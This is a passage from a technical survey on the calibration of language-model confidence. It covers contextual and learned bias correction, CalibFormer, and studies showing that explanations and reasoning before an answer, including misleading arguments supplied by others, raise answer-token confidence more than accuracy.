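Contextual calibration removes label bias but does not by itself make confidence match accuracy. Zhao and colleagues say so in a footnote, comparing their method to zeroing a scale. Suppose a model assigns each of two labels a probability of 0.5 when the input is "N/A", but answers every real question with 0.95 confidence and is right 70% of the time. There is no label bias to remove, so the method changes nothing and the ECE stays at 0.25.

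Contextual calibration can make calibration worse when some labels really are more common than others. If 10% of messages are spam, a calibrated model should give a message with no content about a 10% chance of being spam. The correction would raise this to 50%.

Abbas, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration*, measured both accuracy and ECE before and after contextual calibration. These are their results for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on prompts without examples:

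| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two labels | 66.3% | 58.0% | 0.059 | 0.197 |
| Whether one text implies another | 55.6% | 52.4% | 0.047 | 0.083 |
| Sentiment, five labels | 33.7% | 40.7% | 0.225 | 0.093 |
| News topics | 36.0% | 56.0% | 0.286 | 0.069 |
| Question types | 24.7% | 40.0% | 0.293 | 0.111 |
| DBPedia topics | 19.7% | 48.0% | 0.271 | 0.228 |

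ECE fell on the four tests where accuracy rose, and rose on the two where accuracy fell. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better answers rather than better-calibrated confidence. But changes in accuracy can't fully explain the changes in ECE. On two-label sentiment, for example, ECE rose by 0.138 while accuracy fell by only 0.083.

Abbas and colleagues propose learning the correction from a few labelled examples instead of deriving it from "N/A". The learned correction gave a lower ECE than no correction on all six tests. Extra examples also helped more when used to fit the correction than when added to the prompt. On two-label sentiment, GPT-2 XL was 66.3% accurate with four examples in the prompt. Adding ten more to the prompt raised this to 68.9%, while using the same ten to fit the correction raised it to 86.2%.

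### Other ways to estimate the bias

Later methods mostly keep the idea of a reference point and change where it comes from. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) expresses several of them as one rule for two labels:

answer Positive if ln(P(Positive) / P(Negative)) > c

Without correction, c is 0. Contextual calibration sets c to the log-odds for the content-free input, which is ln(0.618 / 0.382) ≈ 0.48 in the example above. Domain-context calibration uses random words from texts similar to the questions, and batch calibration uses the average over a batch of real questions. Batch calibration needs no artificial input, but if most questions in the batch really are Positive, it treats part of that majority as bias.

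These estimates can also take a lot of computation when a system chooses new examples for every question, because each question then has its own bias. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that estimating each bias separately, typically with three extra runs of the model, is impractical for real-time use.

Contextual calibration can make predictions worse when labels have several tokens. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, applied it to the joint probability of the whole label on eight tests, with five examples per prompt. The average F1 score, which here gives every label equal weight, fell from 54.2 without calibration to 15.4 with it for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 56.5 to 24.1 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

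Suppose the label "Sports" has a probability of 0.02 when the input is "N/A" and 0.30 when it is an article about football, a ratio of 15. The longer label "Business & Finance" rises from 0.00001 to 0.0005. Its probability is still tiny, but its ratio is 50, so it is chosen. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense take the geometric mean of each label's token probabilities before dividing. If "Business & Finance" has three tokens, its ratio becomes the cube root of 50, about 3.7, and "Sports" is chosen instead.

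Their version raised the average F1 score to 63.5 for the 8B model and 64.5 for the 70B model. On the 8B model, it also had the lowest ECE of the methods they compared. The gain on the 70B model indicates that models after GPT-3 still have label bias. However, the correction lowered the 8B model's scores on the two tests with only four or five labels, where the examples already showed the model nearly every label. The correction also shrank as they added more examples.

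### Few-shot prompts and fine-tuning

Developers with a small set of labelled data can put some of it in the prompt or use it to fine-tune the model. In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared four methods on Flan-T5 large, an instruction-tuned model with 783 million parameters: no examples, three examples in the prompt, fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on prompts that contained examples. The training sets had 50 items each, except the one for party manifestos, which had 800. Each cell gives the score (accuracy or F1, in percent) followed by the ECE.

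| Test | No examples | Three examples | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, five labels | 42.0; 0.142 | 37.6; 0.183 | 46.3; 0.403 | 47.1; 0.360 |
| Whether one text implies another | 52.3; 0.356 | 52.2; 0.351 | 61.6; 0.316 | 63.9; 0.280 |
| Hate speech | 37.1; 0.318 | 40.1; 0.271 | 58.0; 0.354 | 59.5; 0.193 |
| Topics in party manifestos | 14.5; 0.432 | 13.0; 0.476 | 35.8; 0.201 | 37.6; 0.214 |
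| Intent of a bank customer | 29.2; 0.231 | 40.1; 0.129 | 80.0; 0.011 | 80.8; 0.002 |

Li and colleagues conclude that miscalibration occurs under every method, but fine-tuning, shown in the last row, nearly eliminated the error. They also ran two tests with two labels each. The ECEs they report for these tests are all above 0.8, which does not fit the model's accuracy of 87% to 96% and the high probability it gave to the right labels.

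Fine-tuning improved every score in the table but made sentiment calibration much worse. Li and colleagues suspect that the model had already seen some of these tests in training, so further training mainly made it more certain. Fine-tuning a larger Flan-T5 lowered the ECE on every test they tried, so the effect may depend on model size.

They then applied batch calibration. On hate speech, it cut the fine-tuned model's ECE from 0.354 to 0.065 and barely changed its score, so bias correction can improve calibration without improving accuracy. But on customer intent, it lowered the fine-tuned model's F1 score from 80.0 to 16.5. That test has a yes/no question for each possible intent, so most of the right answers are presumably "no", and batch calibration would have corrected for this majority as if it were bias.

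Li and colleagues' remedy is to run the same question with different examples or wordings of the prompt, keep the highest probability each label receives, and rescale these values to sum to 1. If two prompts give Positive 0.95 and 0.30, the highest values are 0.95 for Positive and 0.70 for Negative, which rescale to 0.58 and 0.42. Disagreement between prompts therefore lowers confidence. The best variants reduced ECE by 43% on average. On the manifestos, varying both examples and wording lowered ECE from 0.476 with three-example prompts to 0.193, but the F1 score also fell from 13.0 to 11.2, so calibration improved because the model became less confident rather than more accurate.

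### Using the examples to check confidence

The examples in a few-shot prompt have known answers, so they can also serve as a small test of the model's confidence. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) introduces a method called CalibFormer that uses the model's label probabilities for the second example given the first, for the third given the first two, and so on. If the model was 95% confident on most of these examples but often wrong, its 95% confidence on the new question is probably too high as well.

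A small neural network with 0.61 million parameters learns to estimate from this record the probability that the new answer is right. The method then adjusts the temperature until the top label has that probability. This doesn't change the answer, so any improvement in ECE comes from the change in confidence rather than from higher accuracy.

Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three open models and ten classification tasks, with 20 examples per prompt. They tested it on four other models and eight new tasks, including detecting toxic comments, choosing software tools and answering medical questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on only four of the new tasks, with 5, 6 or 8 examples per prompt. The table gives ECE followed by Brier score for randomly chosen examples. These Brier scores sum the squared errors for all labels and can reach 2, so they are not comparable with Brier scores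 for the chosen answer alone.

| Model | No correction | Temperature fitted to the examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.257; 0.646 | 0.091; 0.575 | 0.072; 0.560 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.209; 0.406 | 0.076; 0.372 | 0.055; 0.356 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.102; 0.308 | 0.073; 0.321 | 0.049; 0.298 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.122; 0.246 | 0.082; 0.261 | 0.045; 0.223 |

CalibFormer had the best average ECE and Brier score for all four models. Fitting a temperature to each prompt's examples also reduced ECE considerably, but it worsened the Brier score for Qwen and Gemini, probably because a temperature fitted to a handful of examples varies randomly from prompt to prompt. The resulting errors can partly cancel in the averages used to compute ECE, but not in the Brier score, which is computed from each prediction separately.

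Dhar and colleagues tried subtracting label bias on Phi-4-mini, estimating the bias from the model's predictions on the prompt's own examples, leaving out one at a time. This worsened calibration, raising ECE from 0.257 to 0.278, and lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 56.2%. Averaging over five orders of the examples helped a little, with an ECE of 0.214, but took five runs per question. They tested both methods on this model only.

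Choosing examples similar to the new question lowered Phi-4-mini's uncorrected ECE from 0.257 to 0.183. Accuracy also rose from 59.0% to 69.8%, which is enough to account for the whole drop in ECE. Adding more examples usually raised accuracy too, but improved uncorrected ECE only slightly on average. Calibration error often rises with the first example and falls with more.

Most of CalibFormer's benefit seems to come from checking the model against its examples rather than from the design of the network. On the three open models with 5 to 15 examples, average ECE was 0.181 without correction and 0.054 with CalibFormer. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 0.057 using summary statistics from the same checks.

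The method slightly worsened ECE in a few cases where the model was already well calibrated, such as Qwen3.5-9B on one set of product reviews. Some commercial interfaces don't return probabilities for text in the prompt, so their users need an extra run for each example. The method also requires a fixed list of labels and a clear right answer for every example, so it doesn't extend easily to open-ended text.

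## Why an explanation raises the probability of the answer that follows

An explanation that affects an answer's probability can come from three sources. The developer can add explanations to the solved examples D. The model can write its own explanation e before answering the question x. Someone else can supply reasons r for an answer to x, for example in a user's message or a retrieved document. Real systems often combine all three.

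### Explanations in the examples

An explanation of one question can affect the answer to another by indicating which rule the examples follow. Suppose a prompt contains the examples "9: yes", "15: yes" and "4: no". The rule could be "odd numbers" or "multiples of 3". These rules give different answers for 7, so a model that weights them equally gives each answer a probability of 0.5. If the first example instead reads "9: yes, because it is 3 times 3", the second rule becomes more likely, and the probability of "no" for 7 might rise to 0.9 before the model writes anything.

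*The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) suggests that explanations narrow down what a model infers from ambiguous or difficult examples. It cites *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (2022), in which Lampinen and colleagues put explanations after the answers in the examples. Because an explanation also makes the prompt longer and adds words on the subject, they compared explanations with instructions and other control text. Explanations could improve performance more than these controls did. According to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), the benefit depended on the size of the model and the quality of the explanations.

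The order of answer and explanation in the examples doesn't always matter. *Controlled Generation with Prompt Insertion for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT eight examples of corrected grammar. Explanations improved the models' corrections about equally whether they came before or after the corrected text.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) reports newer control experiments on four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, with six examples per prompt. The models also wrote their own explanations, so the results combine the effect of the examples with the effect of the model's own text. The table shows average accuracy with labels only and with explanations that GPT-4o mini wrote for the examples. The last column shows accuracy after the researchers swapped these explanations among questions from the same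 test, so each question came with another question's explanation.

| Test | Labels only | With explanations | Change after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| True/false logic expressions | 67.1% | 90.0% | −18.1 points |
| Finding the sarcastic sentence | 58.7% | 80.1% | −3.3 |
| School math problems | 72.4% | 76.8% | −2.3 |
| Judgments about causes | 61.9% | 65.0% | −8.6 |
| Common sense | 79.1% | 79.9% | −12.4 |
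| Whether one text implies another | 72.4% | 70.1% | −16.2 |

The researchers measured the changes in the last column against prompts with a slightly different selection of examples, so those changes can't be subtracted exactly from the scores in the column before. On the logic expressions, prompts with that selection scored 92.6%. Swapping the explanations lowered the score to 74.5%, which is still above the 67.1% for labels only. Part of the benefit therefore comes from having any explanation of the right kind in the prompt, probably because it leads the model to write out its own steps. The rest depends on whether the explanation fits its question.

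Better explanations help more. *Post Hoc Explanations of Language Models Can Improve Language Models* (2023) built explanations by scoring which parts of a text mattered most to a small model, GPT-2. With these explanations, GPT-3.5's average accuracy was 72.7% when GPT-2 had first been thoroughly trained on the task, and 65.4% when GPT-2 had not been trained on it. In *FLEx* (Avsian, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), people explained between 4 and 11 of a model's typical mistakes and revised each explanation until it fixed the mistake. A second model condensed the explanations into a short text that was placed at the start of every prompt. Compared with a plain request to reason step by step, this raised accuracy by an average of 8.7 points on questions about hypothetical situations and 1.5 points on school math. When the mistakes were chosen at random, accuracy on school math fell by 5.7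 points.

All these results are accuracies. They show that explanations in the examples change which answer is most probable, but they don't show how much its probability changes.

### One explanation out of many

A model that explains before it answers writes one explanation out of the many it could have written. The probability that it ends up with answer y, whichever explanation it writes, is a weighted sum over all of them:

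S(y) = Σₑ P(e | D, x) · P(y | D, x, e)

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, treat this sum as the model's real confidence in its answer. Nobody can compute the sum exactly, because the number of possible explanations grows exponentially with their length, but sampling several explanations gives an estimate. Answer-token confidence is much easier to compute because it needs only the one explanation the model wrote.

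The difference matters because a model's uncertainty can lie in the choice of explanation. By the chain rule, the log-probability of an explanation and its answer together is a sum of two terms:

ln P(e, y | D, x) = ln P(e | D, x) + ln P(y | D, x, e)

*PiCSAR* (2025) calls the first term reasoning confidence and the second answer confidence. Answer-token confidence captures only the second term. A model can write quite different explanations on different runs and still be nearly certain of its answer at the end of each.

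We can prove that answer-token confidence is at least as high, on average, as the summed probability. Let k be the answer with the highest summed probability, and let top(e) be the probability of whichever answer is most likely after explanation e. No answer can be more probable than the top one, so for every explanation:

top(e) ≥ P(k | D, x, e)

Averaging both sides over the explanations gives:

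Σₑ P(e | D, x) · top(e) ≥ Σₑ P(e | D, x) · P(k | D, x, e) = S(k)

This is Jensen's inequality applied to the maximum, which is a convex function. The two sides are equal only if k is a top answer after every explanation the model might write. Otherwise, the gap comes from the explanations that lead to a different answer, and it grows with how often the model writes them and how much more probable they make that answer than k.

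The inequality holds only on average, so a particular explanation can still leave the model less certain than the sum. It also compares two quantities under the same prompt. A model that answers immediately without explaining has a different distribution over answers, which the inequality doesn't cover.

### The same confidence, earned and unearned

Suppose a question has two options, A and B. Of the explanations the model might write, 60% favor A and 40% favor B, and each gives its own option a probability of 0.98. The summed probability of A is:

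S(A) = 0.6 · 0.98 + 0.4 · 0.02 = 0.596

Yet answer-token confidence is 0.98 on every run, whether the answer is A or B. The gap of 0.384 comes entirely from the explanations that favor B, since 0.4 · (0.98 − 0.02) = 0.384.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions like this one, and A is right on 596 and B on the other 404, so the summed probability is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that the option the explanation favors is unrelated to which option is right. The model then chooses A on 600 questions and is right on 59.6% of them, and it chooses B on 400 questions and is right on 40.4% of them. Its accuracy is 0.6 · 0.596 + 0.4 · 0.404, or about 0.52, while its confidence is 0.98. Choosing A every time would have raised its accuracy to 0.596.

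The opposite happens if the explanations are mostly correct calculations, for example if they favor A on 588 of the 596 questions where A is right and B on 392 of the 404 where B is right.

| | Chooses A, right | Chooses A, wrong | Chooses B, right | Chooses B, wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations carry no information | 358 | 242 | 162 | 238 | 0.52 |
| Explanations are mostly correct | 588 | 12 | 392 | 8 | 0.98 |

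In both rows, the model chooses A on 600 questions and B on 400, and reports a confidence of 0.98 on all of them. Someone who runs each question once and sees only the answers and confidences can't tell the rows apart, even though the 0.98 is perfectly calibrated in the second row.

If every question were run again, the answer would change on 48% of the questions in the first row but on only about 4% in the second, because 0.596 is only an average over questions there. On a question where A is right, nearly all the explanations favor A, and A's summed probability is about 0.97. The inequality therefore proves that confidence is higher after an explanation than in the sum, but whether it is too high depends on what the explanation adds.

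A correct calculation can also raise the summed probability. Suppose a model asked to multiply 17 by 24 gives 408 a probability of 0.35 when it answers immediately. If it first writes "17 times 20 is 340 and 17 times 4 is 68", only an easy addition remains, and the probability of 408 rises to 0.99. If 98% of its explanations get these steps right, the summed probability of 408 is about 0.97. The calculation therefore accounts for nearly all of the rise from 0.35 to 0.99, and the inequality accounts for only the last 0.02.

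Step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy on some kinds of questions but not others. In experiments by Dhaini and colleagues, asking models to reason step by step raised their average accuracy on school math problems from 24.6% to 80.9%, which would have justified a large rise in confidence. On common-sense questions, accuracy went from 76.0% to 75.6%, so a rise in confidence would have been justified only if the models had been underconfident before.

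### When different explanations agree on a wrong answer

A model can also be overconfident when its explanations agree. Asked whether 91 is prime, it could write on every run that 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and must therefore be prime. The summed probability of "yes" would then be as high as the answer-token confidence, and both would be too high, because 91 is 7 × 13.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured how common such repeated errors are. The study drew answers from two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Each model answered every question eight times with a reasoning text and eight times without. Reasoning made the models much more accurate. The share of questions they got right less than half the time fell from 36.9% to 13.6%.

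However, the remaining errors were more alike with reasoning. On a set of 500 math problems, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model. It rose in all ten combinations of model and test. The models got different questions wrong in the two modes, but that doesn't fully explain the increase. Among questions that both modes got wrong at least twice, errors were still more alike with reasoning in all nine combinations that had enough data. When the smaller model reasoned, a higher log-probability for its answer became a sign that the answer was wrong rather than right.

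### How certain the answer token becomes

The worked case assumed that the model is as certain of B after an explanation for B as it is of A after an explanation for A. Bahuguna (2026) tested this in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, using 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Qwen2.5-7B answered each question 64 times, writing an explanation before each answer. For each answer, Bahuguna computed the margin, the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the most likely other letter. If the two letters had probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the margin would be 3.9.

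Answers that differed from the model's most common answer to the same question had a median margin of at least 20.4, which corresponds to odds of more than 700 million to one. Bahuguna set the thresholds for this test in advance and applied them to 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used.

Across questions, the margin weakly predicted whether an answer was right. It was above 10 for 82.0% of right answers and 76.2% of wrong ones. The difference disappeared when Bahuguna compared right and wrong answers to the same question. This matches the first row of the table, where the model's confidence at the end of an explanation doesn't indicate whether the explanation is good. The result comes from one small model without reasoning training, tested on questions with deliberately plausible wrong options.

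One reason for such extreme probabilities is that the explanation often contains the answer. After "so the answer must be B", the final B is almost a copy. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call this implicit answer conditioning and study it in models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model gives a length as 3 inches instead of 2, both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, its confidence in the wrong answer rises as the reasoning converges on that answer, and ends up higher than without reasoning. Across their tests, the probabilities of the answer tokens tended to rise with reasoning whether the answer was right or wrong.

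Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length can't explain the rise. To test the role of the answer itself, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 cases in which the predicted answer appeared in the reasoning, masked every mention of it, and recomputed the probability of the same final answer. They measured how well that probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

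| Text before the answer | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with the same number of random tokens masked | 0.210 |

Hiding the answer restored nearly all of the lost discrimination, and the random masks show that removing words does not by itself explain this. Mentions of the answer therefore seem to cause most of the loss on these questions, which required general knowledge about a picture. The test worked less well on visual math problems, where masking random tokens also made the ranking much worse, probably because it destroyed steps of the calculation.

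The appearance of an answer in the text doesn't show that the model has decided on it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used a probe, a tool that tries to read the coming answer from a model's internal state. The probe recovered the final answer 17.8% of the time at the end of the prompt and 18.1% halfway through the explanation, both close to chance, and 56.9% just before the answer line. But when the explanation was about to name a wrong option for the first time and had not yet mentioned the final answer, the probe identified that wrong option 96.6% of the time. A strong signal for an option may therefore mean only that the model is about to write it.

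### Reasons supplied by someone else

Reasons from another source can act on the answer directly, and they can also change the explanation that the model writes. The sum from before then becomes:

S(y | r) = Σₑ P(e | D, x, r) · P(y | D, x, r, e)

*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on questions from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. The red herring lowered the share of written reasoning that matched the reference solution from 57.9% to 45.9%.

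In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) directly tested how supplied reasons affect Qwen3.5-27B, which was prompted to write two to four sentences of reasoning before its answer. Ni took 300 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven trials and added a note naming a wrong option, with or without a persuasive false argument for it. The error rate was about 1% without a note. It was 21.7% when the note alone came after the options, and 40.4% when the false argument was added there. The error rate was highest, at 67.2%, when the argument came before the question.

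The error rate also depended on the note's wording and supposed author. Attributing the note to a professor or the session's organizer, instead of another participant, raised the error rate by about 10 points for a bare note and 25 points for one with an argument. A confident tone raised it by 16 and 27 points, respectively, compared with a hesitant one. In the worst combination, the model got 90.0% of these questions wrong. When the note was correct and included a true explanation, none of the replies that the model finished were wrong.

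Ni also used 100 questions that the model got right only some of the time, to see whether an earlier explanation keeps the model from changing its answer. In some runs, the prompt included the model's reasoning and answer from a previous run before the note. The table shows how often a wrong note turned a right answer into a wrong one, and how often a correct note fixed a wrong answer.

| Note | Effect | No earlier answer shown | Earlier reasoning and answer shown |
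|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, without reasons | Right answers lost | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Wrong, with false reasons | Right answers lost | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Correct, without reasons | Wrong answers fixed | 80.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct, with true reasons | Wrong answers fixed | 95.0% | 71.4% |

An explanation already in the text made the answer harder to change, whether or not it was right. Without any note, 21.4% of wrong answers still changed when no earlier answer was shown, and 8.5% changed when one was, so the notes account for only part of the corrections. Reasons had a much larger effect than a bare claim when the model's earlier answer was shown.

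These figures count changed answers, so they show which way supplied reasons move the probabilities, but not how far. If a false argument lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.99 to 0.60, the model might still give that answer, and the question would count as unaffected. Models also differ greatly in how easily their answers change. Ni cites an experiment by Kumar and Chopra (2026) in which a note from a "verified source" changed 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

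False reasons seem to be especially persuasive to a model when another model wrote them. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added fallacious justifications to probability problems. Accuracy fell most when the justification came from another model's wrong answer rather than from the researchers. The paper suggests that such text resembles a correct answer in its wording and structure. This is a concern for systems in which models read each other's work, since one model's mistake may come with an argument that convinces the next.

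### People also become more confident when they explain

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, found that seven models gave their answers on MMLU higher probabilities when they reasoned before answering. They compare this with the finding from psychology that people become more confident in an answer when they explain it. They cite Derek Koehler's 1991 article "Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment" and use the phrase "explaining is believing". They add that confidence is only loosely related to correctness in both people and models.

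They explain the effect in models by saying that a convincing argument for an option makes that option a more likely continuation of the text. They leave open whether models' confidence follows the same patterns as people's, so the similarity is a reason to compare models with people, but not evidence that the cause is the same in both.

Arguments written by others can have a similar effect. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) had a language model write short arguments for and against possible answers, and told it to make the best case "no matter what". The arguments changed how plausible both people and language models found the answers.

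Ni's experiment found little sign that a language model sticks to an explanation because it is the model's own. The model's earlier reasoning reduced the effect of a bare wrong note by 22.3 points when it appeared as the model's previous reply, and by 22.2 points when the same text appeared as another participant's solution. With a false argument, the reductions were 16.3 and 15.8 points. The data can't rule out a difference of about five points, but most of the protection came from having the reasoning in the text, regardless of who was said to have written it.

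## Calibration of the answer token after an explanation

An explanation usually raises the probability of the answer that follows, but calibration gets worse only if accuracy rises less than confidence does. Suppose a model answers immediately with an average confidence of 0.65 and gets 60% of the questions right. When it explains first, its confidence rises to 0.90. If accuracy rises to 88%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02, but if accuracy rises only to 65%, the gap grows to 0.25.

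A clean test would give one model the same questions with and without an explanation, measure the probability of the answer each time, and compare expected calibration error (ECE) between the two conditions at equal accuracy. Most published studies have only some of these features.

### From no examples to eight

In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*, Zhang and colleagues tracked accuracy and ECE as they increased the number of solved examples in the prompt from zero to eight. They mainly used LLaMA, a family of base models Meta released in 2023. On classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, the examples gave labels without explanations. On reasoning tasks, the examples included explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before answering.

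ECE changed in opposite directions on two of the reasoning tests. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA's accuracy rose from 35.6% without examples to 65.3% with eight, while its ECE rose from 0.048 to 0.289. On StrategyQA, which has yes/no questions that require combining several facts, the model's ECE fell from 0.204 to 0.152.

The CommonsenseQA result is strong evidence of worse calibration, because higher accuracy would normally lower the ECE of an overconfident model. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at most 0.404 without examples. With eight examples, it was about 0.94 if the model was overconfident at every confidence level. In that case, average confidence rose by at least 0.54 and accuracy by only 0.30.

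Comparing a prompt without examples to one with eight examples gives only weak evidence about the effect of explanations. The examples add labels as well as explanations, and labels alone can shift a model's probabilities considerably. Comparing the reasoning tasks with the classification tasks doesn't isolate the effect of explanations either, because the tasks also differ in subject and difficulty.

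In their tests, Zhang and colleagues found that calibration tended to get worse with the first few examples and then improve with more. Dhar and colleagues later saw a similar pattern with examples that contained only labels, so the pattern doesn't depend on explanations. LLaMA models that other developers had tuned on instructions or conversations were more accurate than the originals but less well calibrated. Zhang and colleagues also had people examine the models' answers and explanations. Among the wrong answers, the share with high confidence grew with model size and the number of examples.

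These errors were harder to correct than expected. Temperature scaling, which fits a single temperature, brought only limited gains. A scaling-binning calibrator reduced the errors more consistently. It fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy, sorts the curve's values into bins, and outputs the average of each bin.

### Seven models on MMLU

Fu and colleagues came closer to a well-controlled test. They gave seven models the more than 15,000 questions in MMLU under two prompts, which shared a solved example about a car's average speed. In the direct prompt, the example gave the answer without the calculation, and the model had to reply with only a letter. In the reasoning prompt, the example included the calculation, and the model had to consider at least three steps before giving its letter. Fu and colleagues then compared the probability of the chosen letter under the two prompts.

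The average probability rose for all seven models, and the p-values were below 10⁻¹⁰. With this many questions, even a tiny change can be statistically significant, so the size of the change is more informative. Accuracy also rose, which would justify some extra confidence, but it can't explain why the probability assigned to wrong answers rose more than the probability assigned to right ones.

Part of this difference may be a ceiling effect, because the wrong answers started with lower probabilities on average and had more room to rise. An answer with a probability of 0.95 can gain at most 0.05, while one at 0.60 can gain up to 0.40. Whatever the cause, fewer wrong answers have a low probability after reasoning, so using low probability as a warning sign catches fewer errors.

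The table shows the ECE for all questions and for only the questions on which the model chose the same option under both prompts.

| Model | All questions, direct | All questions, reasoning | Same answer, direct | Same answer, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
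| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Reasoning raised the ECE of five models on the full set of questions, although Gemma's rose by only 0.01. The two Llama models have nearly identical results because Meta made the 11-billion-parameter model by adding image input to the 8-billion-parameter one, so they hardly count as separate evidence.

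The ECE of the two OpenAI models fell, probably because they made fewer mistakes. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 1, its ECE equals its error rate. Its Brier score is twice its error rate if the squared errors are summed over all the options, as they seem to be in this study. With reasoning, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.11 and a Brier score of 0.22, the scores of a model that is always certain and right 89% of the time. Its scores with the direct prompt, 0.13 and 0.28, nearly fit this pattern. GPT-4o therefore seems to have been nearly certain of most answers under both prompts, so reasoning probably lowered its ECE by lowering its error rate.

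### Questions with the same answer under both prompts

The last two columns of the table provide a better test of calibration because they cover only questions where the model chose the same option under both prompts. Accuracy on these questions is therefore identical, and any change in ECE must come from confidence. Reasoning raised the ECE of all seven models, by 0.15 for the Llama models and 0.02 for GPT-4o. The Brier score rose for six models and stayed at 0.17 for GPT-4o.

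This is the study's strongest evidence that calibration got worse, not just that confidence rose. Fu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning causes the overconfidence, since the answers were the same. But the reasoning prompt both adds an explanation to the solved example and asks the model for its own, so the design doesn't isolate the effect of either.

The selection also leaves out every question on which reasoning changed the answer, and those may be the questions where it helped most. If the model switched from a wrong answer to a right one and became more confident, the extra confidence was justified, but this comparison doesn't count it. The increases in the last two columns therefore don't measure the total effect of reasoning on calibration.

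The size of the effect also depends on the set-up. Step-by-step reasoning raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU by 0.17 in the study by Fu and colleagues, but by only 0.033 in *Mind the Gap* with the better of the two ways of reading the answer letter. The two studies used different prompts and answer formats.

### Subjects and individual answers

Confidence rose in all 57 subjects for nearly every model. The largest increases were mostly in science subjects, where reasoning also tended to improve accuracy. In subjects that need little reasoning, such as history or moral disputes, reasoning barely changed accuracy and often lowered it. The models' confidence in their wrong answers still rose considerably.

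Fu and colleagues give two examples of how weakly the answer's probability is related to the quality of the reasoning. In the first, the model had to choose which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrote that bradycardia, a slow heartbeat, is a symptom, but then chose it as the option that isn't. The choice was correct, and its probability was about 10 percentage points higher than without reasoning.

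In the second example, the model had to judge whether two actions were clearly morally wrong. It decided that telling a two-year-old to get out and never come back was not clearly wrong, so it chose the wrong option. Its argument was coherent and led directly to that option, but it gave the option a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% in cases where the reasoning was correct. Fu and colleagues take this as a sign that confidence after reasoning can still carry some information. Two examples can't show how often it does, and neither can ECE, because it doesn't measure discrimination.

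### Open-ended questions

The results are more mixed when the model has to write an answer instead of choosing a letter. Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025), in *Influences on LLM Calibration*, tested 12 instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of factual questions. One prompt asked only for a short answer, another asked the model to think step by step but contained no examples, and a third contained six example questions with answers but no explanations. A separate language model judged whether each answer matched the reference.

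The table shows the averages for the five largest models on Natural Questions, the hardest of the four sets. AUC is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of answers selected by confidence. A higher AUC means confidence better identifies right answers.

| Prompt | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer only | 0.422 | 0.404 | 0.711 |
| Step by step | 0.383 | 0.396 | 0.630 |
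| Six examples without explanations | 0.266 | 0.320 | 0.595 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for four of the five models and raised it from 0.412 to 0.452 for the other. The six examples lowered it for all five, and by more. However, AUC fell for every model under both prompts, so the models' confidence became less useful for deciding which answers to trust.

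ECE fell partly because calibration was so poor to begin with. These models were often right on less than 40% of the questions while giving their answers high probabilities, so almost any change that raised accuracy or lowered the probabilities would have reduced ECE. The six examples improved accuracy more than the other prompts did. Xia and colleagues report that the examples also led to longer answers. They measured confidence as the joint probability of the whole answer, which falls with length, so longer answers could explain both the lower ECE and the lower AUC.

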